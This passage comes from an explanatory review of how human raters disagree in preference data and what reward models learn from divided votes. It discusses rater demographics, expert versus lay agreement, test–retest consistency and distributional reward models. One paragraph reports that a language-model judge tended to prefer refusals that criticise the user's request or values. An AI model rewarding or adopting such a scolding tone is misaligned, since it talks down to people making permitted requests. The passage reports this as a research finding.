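When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions a little. Adding each rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics as well made no real difference. When the test used raters who were not in the training data, neither helped. An identification number can't be expected to help with a new rater, but demographics should still have helped if the model had learned how women or graduates tend to rate.

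Orlikowski and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of demographics for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. For these people, the demographic description identified a single person. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn that rater's habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Among raters with common combinations, demographics gave no consistent improvement.

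This is consistent with Pei and Jurgens, because the model had to predict an exact rating, and an average shift of 0.2 points would rarely change whether a 3 or a 4 was the best guess. A larger model with more data might also pick up patterns that this one missed. But the study suggests that differences between individuals matter far more than differences between these groups. The answers a user has liked before would therefore be a better guide than the user's group to whether they will like the brisk tax answer.

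Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used the same ratings in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* to test whether language models rate more like one demographic group than others. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the POPQUORN emails, and measured how far each human rating was from the model's. Black raters' scores were about 0.15 points further from the models' scores than White raters' scores were. Gender and age made no significant difference, and demographics as a whole explained little of the variation.

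Schäfer and colleagues report the largest gap for education. People who hadn't finished high school were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the models than everyone else. But the sample contained only 76 ratings from such people. It averaged about 22 ratings per person, so these probably came from three or four raters, whose individual tastes could account for the whole gap.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, counted how often three other models gave exactly the same label as a human rater, in four datasets that included POPQUORN politeness. By far the best predictor of a match was how much the human raters disagreed about the text. Brown and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic, because a model can't match many of the raters when they all gave different labels. The rater's demographics mattered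 much less, and the models matched White raters more often in some datasets and other raters more often in another. HUMAINE, a study of chatbot conversations, likewise found that demographics explain only about 1 per cent of how people judge.

Group differences still matter to anyone who needs a group's average. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) again found significant differences by gender, age and education in 1,000 of the POPQUORN politeness ratings, with the largest between age groups. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for raters aged 50 and over, even when given examples of human ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that group's average more accurately by spending more of a small budget for human ratings on that group. The average tone that suits older users might therefore need to be measured separately.

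### Training

Some of the largest differences in agreement are between people with and without training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. The researchers also trained 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one of these authors.

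Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. For some pairs, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style. For others, they chose the better-written passage. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the preferences mainly as odds ratios, which can make them look stronger than they are. They describe the experts' preference for human writing over the prompted models as six- to eightfold, but this corresponds to choosing the human passage a little over 70 per cent of the time. The table converts all the odds ratios to percentages and gives Fleiss's kappa for each group:

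| AI passage and question | Experts choosing AI | Experts' kappa | Lay readers choosing AI | Lay readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted: better written? | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained on the author: closer to the style? | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Trained on the author: better written? | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

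In every row, the experts agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. With the prompted models, the experts thought the human passages were better written, while the lay readers leaned towards the AI passages. Both groups preferred the AI passages once the model had trained on the author's books.

With a kappa of 0.08, two lay readers would have agreed about which passage was better written around 55 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. But about 19 lay readers judged each of these pairs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.08 between individuals gives their average a reliability of about 0.62, so the lay readers did share a preference, but one so weak that it shows only when many judgments are averaged.

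Training may not explain all the difference between the groups. The experts earned $75 or $100 for every ten comparisons, and the lay readers about $15 an hour, so the experts may have read more carefully. The experts also came from a few similar programmes and had written the human passages that they and their colleagues were judging.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) covers conversations closer to a chatbot's work: 200 real exchanges in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Experts, crowd workers and language models rated the support on 21 aspects of empathy, taken from four existing frameworks. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts was mostly low. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 depending on the aspect, with a median of 0.33. The language models agreed with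 the experts almost as much as the experts agreed with one another, and more than the crowd workers did.

The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. The researchers call this "empathy inflation" and suggest that it may come from a lack of training in the frameworks. The term implies that the experts' ratings are correct, but people who want comfort usually lack that training too, and may hear a message much as the crowd workers did.

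### What experts agree about

Experts might agree because they notice features that are really in the text, such as clichés. Someone who has read a lot of fiction can recognise a stale phrase that seems fresh to a newcomer. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among the passages from prompted models, experts were less likely to choose those that an AI-detection program rated most machine-like, while lay readers were much less sensitive to this. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect among experts.

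Experts can't have agreed only because they recognised AI writing, since they agreed more when it was harder to detect. The same detection program identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of those from models trained on an author's work. The experts' kappa for writing quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the others.

Or experts might agree because they learned the same conventions. Students in writing programmes read many of the same books and criticise one another's work, so they could come to share a taste for restraint and a dislike of explanation. Experts trained for another market, such as editors of romance novels, might agree with one another just as much but choose different winners. The empathy ratings fit this explanation well, because the experts applied frameworks that crowd workers had never studied. Someone trained in different frameworks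 might give the same message a different score.

People can agree without writing down the rules, though one might expect experts to be able to write them down if they were only following conventions. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one language model label texts for a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model used the labelled texts to write an instruction meant to reproduce the labels. The researchers repeated this for about 1,200 concepts and estimated which ones, such as "comic voice", even much larger models would struggle to convey in words. People still agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of these hard-to-convey concepts.

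These people may be perceiving something that is hard to describe, or they may have absorbed a convention without putting it into words, as most people do with the grammar of their first language. Spangher and colleagues found that the difficult concepts tend to involve awareness of identity and social groups, which makes a shared convention quite plausible.

High agreement among experts doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. It would help to check the experts' judgments against evidence that doesn't come from other experts in the same tradition. Researchers could hide a genuine passage by Han Kang among the imitations and see whether experts pick it out more often than lay readers do. For empathy, they could ask the person who described the problem whether the reply helped. It is much harder to think of such a check for writing quality.

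The experts probably do notice more about style, since clichés and an author's habits are real features of a text, but that doesn't make their preferences more correct. A reward model trained on the experts' choices would have more consistent labels to learn from. On the prompted passages, however, it would learn to mark down the writing that lay readers slightly preferred, and most people who ask a chatbot everyday questions, such as what to do about a late tax return, are lay readers.

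## Whether the same reader gives the same verdict twice

When lay readers barely agree about which passage is better written, they may have firm but different tastes, or they may each be choosing almost at random. A low agreement coefficient fits either explanation because it only compares people with one another. To tell which is right, researchers need a test–retest study, in which the same people judge the same material again once they have had time to forget their first answers.

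### Agreement with oneself and with others

Suppose again that raters choose the warm tax answer 70 per cent of the time, so that two of them agree 58 per cent of the time. If seven in ten raters always choose the warm answer and the rest never do, every rater will repeat their own choice. If instead every rater wavers, choosing it seven times in ten, each will repeat their own choice only 58 per cent of the time.

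More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that rater *i* picks the warm answer. If each choice is independent of the last, then on average

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how far people have lasting differences. A variance can't be negative, so people should not agree with one another more than with themselves unless something shifts many of them between the two sessions.

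Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, lay out the four possible combinations and suggest what causes each. The table adds what each would mean for a reward:

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own answers** | The question is straightforward, and one score can serve everyone. | People have firm but different views. One score can follow only the majority, but a separate score for each user could do better. |
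| **Raters change their answers** | Raters share an error, or their values have changed together. In the second case, the score was right once and is now out of date. | The text is ambiguous, the task is hard or the raters are careless. A score has little to track. |

In the bottom right-hand case, the Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers nearly equal scores. That is reasonable if people were indifferent between the answers, but not if they were careless.

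### How often people repeat themselves

Researchers seldom check whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this agreement, over half of them about machine translation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on annotation, very few of whom measured it. One interviewee thought measuring it was especially important for subjective tasks, because a rater's understanding of what they are rating changes as they work.

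Abercrombie and colleagues also ran a test of their own. Sixteen American crowd workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later:

| Question | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
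| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Overall, people contradicted themselves about 26 per cent of the time and one another about 33 per cent. Most of the disagreement between two people would therefore have appeared if the same person had answered twice. Even the most consistent of the 16 workers repeated only 81.5 per cent of their labels, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless workers. However, the researchers chose texts that had divided earlier raters, and people would probably be more consistent about ordinary ones.

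The test did not confirm the suggested causes. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories did not predict how well the workers agreed with themselves or with others. The researchers also struggled to agree on the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

Repeat ratings can also mislead when researchers pick the texts for being difficult. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. The set included texts on which the two had originally differed by more than 50 points, and differences that large tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nobody's views have changed. The result may therefore not be an unusual case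 of two raters changing their judgments in the same way.

The evidence closest to reward data comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user. Ten people compared pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The form also offered "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to or from that option rather than from one answer to the other.

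Taken at face value, the 68 per cent figure limits how well even a reward model built for a single person can predict that person's choices. If people were equally unsure about every pair and always chose a side, they would pick their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that captured each person's leanings perfectly could then predict only 80 per cent of their choices. If people were instead certain about some pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, the limit would be 68 per cent.

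People were least consistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the test less noisy, but many preferences between two tones are probably slight, so a developer who did the same could leave out most of the difficult judgments about tone.

No published study appears to have had the same readers rate the warmth, politeness or formality of the same texts twice. HUMAINE, the study of chatbot conversations, didn't include a retest either. Lahiri collected two rounds of formality ratings, but from different groups of workers, and group averages can be fairly stable even if each person's ratings change.

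Replacing people with a language model wouldn't guarantee consistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models changed about 14 per cent of their verdicts when researchers re-ran them on the same pairs of answers.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People may sometimes contradict themselves because they had no preference to begin with. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

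Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What produces it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer. | Ask again later. The answer changes, although the content gives little reason to prefer anything. |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. | Reword the item without changing its meaning. The answer changes. |
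| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, or the form influences the answer. | Reverse the order of the options, or look for senseless scores, such as a high one for a reply that only repeats the question. |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view or taste. | The answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits the rater's other views and behaviour. |

When a rater likes both tax answers equally but has to pick one, the choice is a non-attitude. Another rater might choose the warm answer when the instructions mention "worried users" and the brisk one when they mention "users who need help quickly". That rater is constructing a preference, and the choice still contains some information, because a user's worry or urgency is a good reason to prefer the answer that suits it.

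None of the retests can detect a rater who consistently interprets the question differently from other raters. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both could still repeat their choices perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

Which parts of an answer a rater reads can also affect the verdict. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared chatbot answers whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They reread something in 54 per cent of trials, and they skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier ones. Raters who moved back and forth more, or read for longer, tended to agree less with others. A rater who misses a kind closing line the first time and notices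 it the second could change their verdict even if their taste stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57 per cent of these as non-attitudes, 32 per cent as constructed preferences, 9 per cent as measurement artifacts and 2 per cent, a single case, as a genuine but unsettled preference. The researchers selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

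In the most striking case, a user said "Hello" and scored the chatbot's reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because a greeting gives no plausible basis for a preference. But someone could reasonably find the greeting too cheerful, or score it lower after seeing a better one. The classification also relied partly on the kind of content, so the finding that all the inconsistencies about generic content were non-attitudes is less informative than it sounds. Still, someone whose scores for the same greeting vary this much probably has no settled preference about it.

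The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a more technically worded equivalent. Some of these people may not have understood that the requests were equivalent.

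Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also report in the abstract that this moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

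The more consistent raters gave the higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters could remove people with more moderate views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

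These data concern values and harm, not tone. They show that filtering raters by consistency can change the majority's verdict, but a developer can't use them to predict how many judgments of warmth would change, or in which direction.

### The same passage under a different name

A reader's judgment can also depend on who they think wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two passages better matched the style. Some saw no information about authorship, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped:

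| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI passages' share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Each person saw only one kind of labelling, so the study didn't test whether one reader judges the same way twice. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so swapping the labels would probably have changed at least about one in seven of people's judgments.

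In another experiment, 14 models judged the same pairs under both sets of labels. They reversed their choice in 32.5 per cent of pairs, usually in favour of whichever passage was labelled human. Their explanations changed too. For example, GPT-4o mini praised the phonetic spellings in Queneau's Cockney version when the labels were correct, but criticised the same passage as exaggerated when they were swapped.

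People resisted the labels better when they could check the answer. One exercise bans the letter "e", which GPT-4's version used nine times. When the labels were swapped, so that this version was called human, 18 per cent of people chose it, compared with 39 per cent when the labels were correct. Only about 30 people judged it in each group. The models' rate rose from 29 per cent with the correct labels to 64 per cent with the swapped ones, and some models wrote that the passage avoided the letter.

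Two researchers independently recorded which criteria appeared in a sample of 98 pairs of the models' explanations. Their kappa was 0.71 for formal constraints, such as a banned letter, but only 0.34 for whether the voice sounded natural. These figures measure how far the researchers agreed in classifying comments about the passages, not in judging the passages themselves. Comments about voice were also rare, which lowers kappa, and raw agreement was still above 70 per cent. Much of the difficulty was in deciding whether a comment concerned voice, because when both researchers thought it did, they nearly always agreed on whether it was praise or criticism.

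These experiments measured how well a passage fits a style, not how warm it sounds. But if authorship affects perceived warmth in a similar way, developers should be careful about training a chatbot on judgments of human messages. The raters for the Stanford Politeness Corpus imagined that a co-worker had written each request. A user who knows that a machine wrote "That's a horrible thing to realise" might read the sympathy differently.

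### When everyone changes together

Norms of tone also change over time. Letter writers once routinely signed off as "your obedient servant", but today a bank would seem to be joking if it did. Readers in each period could agree almost perfectly about such a phrase and still disagree with readers from the other period. Abercrombie and colleagues call this pattern value change and suggest that movements such as #MeToo could cause it much faster.

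It is harder to say how much norms of tone change over the few years that a developer might reuse a set of labels. Language models could speed up the change by making some phrases very common. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that each model's answers had become more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The way a model opens and closes its answers was among the features that best distinguished it from other models. Regular users could therefore learn a model's habits, and a familiar opening might come to affect them as Haverals and Martin's "AI-generated" label affected readers. This is plausible, but neither study tested whether readers turn against such phrases.

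If raters' preferences change over time, a reward model fitted to old labels won't reflect the change. Suppose 70 per cent of raters once preferred answers that began "Great question!", and only 40 per cent do now. A reward model fitted to the old labels would score that opening 0.85 points higher than the alternative, while one fitted to new labels would score it 0.41 points lower. Training on the old scores would continue to encourage a phrase that most raters no longer prefer. The developer wouldn't see a drop in accuracy when testing the reward model on comparisons from the original collection, because those labels are just as old.

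The developer could detect the change by showing some of the old comparisons to the original raters and to a new group. If both groups now dislike "Great question!", the norm has probably changed. If only the new group does, the two groups may just have different tastes.

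## What a reward model learns from divided raters, and what its accuracy shows

Even when labels are fresh and raters are careful, people often split over which of two tones they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns that split into a gap between two scores. Developers usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. A reward model can therefore be as accurate as possible and still exaggerate how much people prefer one tone to another.

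### From a split vote to a score gap

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer the warm tax answer to the brisk one, and the reward model gives the warm answer a lead of *d* points. It then predicts that a rater will choose the warm answer with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Over many raters, the training penalty averages

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the penalty is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$. Solving for *d* gives

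$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60/40 split therefore produces a lead of log 1.5, or 0.41 points. An even split produces no lead, and a 95/5 split produces one of 2.94 points.

So far, the gap just reproduces the vote. But developers often combine the votes on each pair into a single majority label before training. If 60 per cent of people prefer the warm answer, the chance that most of five randomly chosen raters prefer it is

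$$0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) = 0.68$$

Any one pair gets only one majority label. Over many similar pairs, though, the warm answer wins 68 per cent of the labels, and the reward model learns a lead of 0.77 points instead of 0.41. Hiring more raters makes the exaggeration worse:

| Raters per pair | Majority labels for the warm answer | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
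| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

People are divided to the same degree in every row. A larger panel is more likely to identify the more popular answer, but the majority label doesn't record how much more popular it is. A developer can keep this information by training on each vote separately or on the share of votes each answer received.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Leads of 0.41, 0.77 and 5 points all put the warm answer first, so all three match the choices of the same 60 per cent of raters. The developer could detect the problem with a calibration test, by collecting the pairs for which the reward model predicts that 68 per cent of raters will choose the favoured answer and checking whether 68 per cent did. The size of the lead matters later, when the developer trains the main model to get higher scores from the reward model.

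### What the gap leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated gap doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes the usual situation, in which each rater has their own score for every answer, random noise affects each choice, and the developer fits one reward model to everyone's choices.

A reward gap of 0.41 between the warm and brisk answers could mean that everyone has the same mild preference for the warm one and picks it six times in ten. It could also mean that 20 per cent of people always pick the warm answer, while the other 80 per cent don't care and choose at random, so half of them (another 40 per cent) pick it too. Switching to the brisk answer would disappoint everyone slightly in the first case and a fifth of users badly in the second.

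A reward model can also favour an answer that a minority strongly dislikes. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the warm answer by one point on their own scale and choose it 73 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent find it insulting, prefer the brisk one by five points and almost never choose the warm one. The warm answer gets 51 per cent of the votes overall, so the reward model scores it slightly higher. If the developer averaged people's own scores instead, the brisk answer would lead by 0.8 points.

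It isn't clear that the developer should average raters' reactions, because one person's irritation is hard to compare with another's mild pleasure. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, to count votes and mostly ignore how strongly raters feel.

### How often raters diverge, and why

For years, outsiders could hardly study such disagreements because public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or gave only a combined label. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of two datasets to release the individual labels.

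In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and either called a tie or said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

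To find out why, Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each. These are the most relevant causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
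| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns may not add up to 100. In MultiPref, raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better (20 per cent).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. This seems right, since verbosity alone accounts for more disagreements than errors do in both datasets. But with only 50 pairs per dataset, each cause's percentage could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also assigned the causes by interpreting the examples themselves, and they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

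None of the study's categories is warmth or politeness. Some disagreements about tone probably fall under aesthetic taste or refusals, and others may have gone unnoticed because the answers also differed in length. The study is good evidence that people differ over style, broadly defined, but it doesn't show how often they differ over tone.

### Confidence on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on the language model Llama 3 8B, and measured how confident they were. For each test pair, they took the answer the reward model preferred and recorded the predicted probability that a rater would choose it. These are the averages for MultiPref:

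| Kind of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The reward models' confidence was about the same whether raters were divided or agreed. In HelpSteer2, with majority labels, it was slightly lower for pairs that divided raters (0.72) than for pairs they agreed on (0.75).

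Training on every vote reduced the exaggeration, as expected from the arithmetic of majority votes, but it reduced confidence on agreed pairs by almost as much. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fully explain this, because it allows a small gap on a divided pair and a large one on an agreed pair. The reward models apparently hadn't learned to recognise from the text which answers would divide people. A larger model trained on more than 10,000 pairs might do better.

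Replacing the reward model with a language model that compares two answers directly didn't help much either. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged, against 73 per cent of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about two refusals, the judge chose the one that criticised the user's request or values in 65 per cent of cases, and the other one in 25 per cent. A developer who used this judge to score refusals could end up rewarding a scolding tone that people disagreed about.

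### Rewards with a spread

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. Their main version assumes the distribution is a bell curve and predicts its average and spread. They assume that a rater calls a tie when their scores for two answers differ by less than 0.5, reports a slight preference when the difference is 0.5 to 1.5, and reports a significant preference when it is larger. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted proportions of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the raters' labels as closely as possible.

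Suppose the two tax answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across raters, about 90 per cent of raters should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13 per cent should, and 62 per cent should strongly prefer one answer or the other. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

The researchers tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which raters' preferences diverged. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

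| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution over the 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The remedy improved AUROC by about 0.16 on MultiPref, and by a similar amount on HelpSteer2 when the reward model predicted the full distribution of scores. Accuracy hardly changed, so two reward models can have the same accuracy even though only one contains any information about which answers divide people. Still, an AUROC of 0.615 means the model ranks the two pairs correctly only about 62 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer needs special treatment.

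Strength labels seem to matter, because differences between raters are hard to learn from choices alone. An earlier version of the method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, used only which answer each rater preferred, and Zhang and colleagues found that it reached just 53 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the idea behind that earlier version as treating differences between people as part of what a model should learn, rather than noise to average away.

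Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that choices alone leave the scale of the spread undetermined. In their bell-curve model,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where *r* is an answer's average score, *s* is its spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves every probability unchanged. A 60/40 vote fits a lead of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a lead of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons among many answers might still show which are relatively divisive, but one comparison between two tax answers can't.

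Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels for each answer, which record whether its score is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of people put the warm answer above the low threshold and 16 per cent put it above the high one, its average score is 0 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 per cent, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2. Asking people "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this excellent?" therefore reveals the spread of their scores, which asking them to choose between two answers doesn't.

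The method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences, but the researchers generated the extra labels from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges instead of asking people. A single machine score for an answer doesn't measure how much human reactions to it vary, so the learned spread may partly reflect the scoring model's errors.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so if some people love the warm answer and others hate it, the curve would represent them as one group centred on indifference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings in HelpSteer2 often form clusters or opposing groups rather than a small scatter around an average. The paper's reward model can predict several peaks, and it predicted them more often when raters disagreed more. But each answer has only a handful of ratings, so some apparent clusters will be due to chance.

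Developers can also make a reward model less overconfident by recording how strong each preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that training on the strength of preferences as well as their direction made predictions less confident when the preferences were slight.

### Style without obvious errors

A reward model can score well on ordinary preference data by spotting mistakes rather than judging style. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tries to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by twenty language models. The texts range from poems and stories to apology letters and advertisements. An automatic check removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

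Eleven raters then completed eight hours of training and scored texts from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, chose the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. The reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging, reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese.

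The paper overstates the difference between the two kinds of reward model. The 81.8 per cent is the best model's result in its better language. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50 and 63 per cent, and all three averaged about 65 per cent across both languages. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9 per cent, and those with special reasoning modes did no better than the rest. Something about the best model's training probably contributed more to its result than reasoning first did.

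The standard reward models also varied around their average. One, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6 per cent in English, which is far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Another was designed for mathematics, so its poor performance on poetry is not very informative. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying error. Counting those results once would raise the overall average to only 53.5 per cent, which would not change the main finding.

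Disagreement among raters doesn't explain why the standard models scored so low. The strongest evidence is that one model predicted 81.8 per cent of the English labels, which would have been impossible if the labels limited every model to about 53 per cent. The selected pairs should also be clearer cases than most. Agreement between two of three raters isn't demanding, since at least two must agree whenever all three choose a side, but these pairs also had large score differences. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.91 out of 3 and the others 1.60.

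It is less certain that the best model recognised good style, because the texts were only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A useful comparison would be the accuracy of a rule that always chooses the longer text.

The large swings between genres also call for caution. One reward model scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8 per cent, but 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11 would give the same figures, so the scores may be based on as few as 11 test items.

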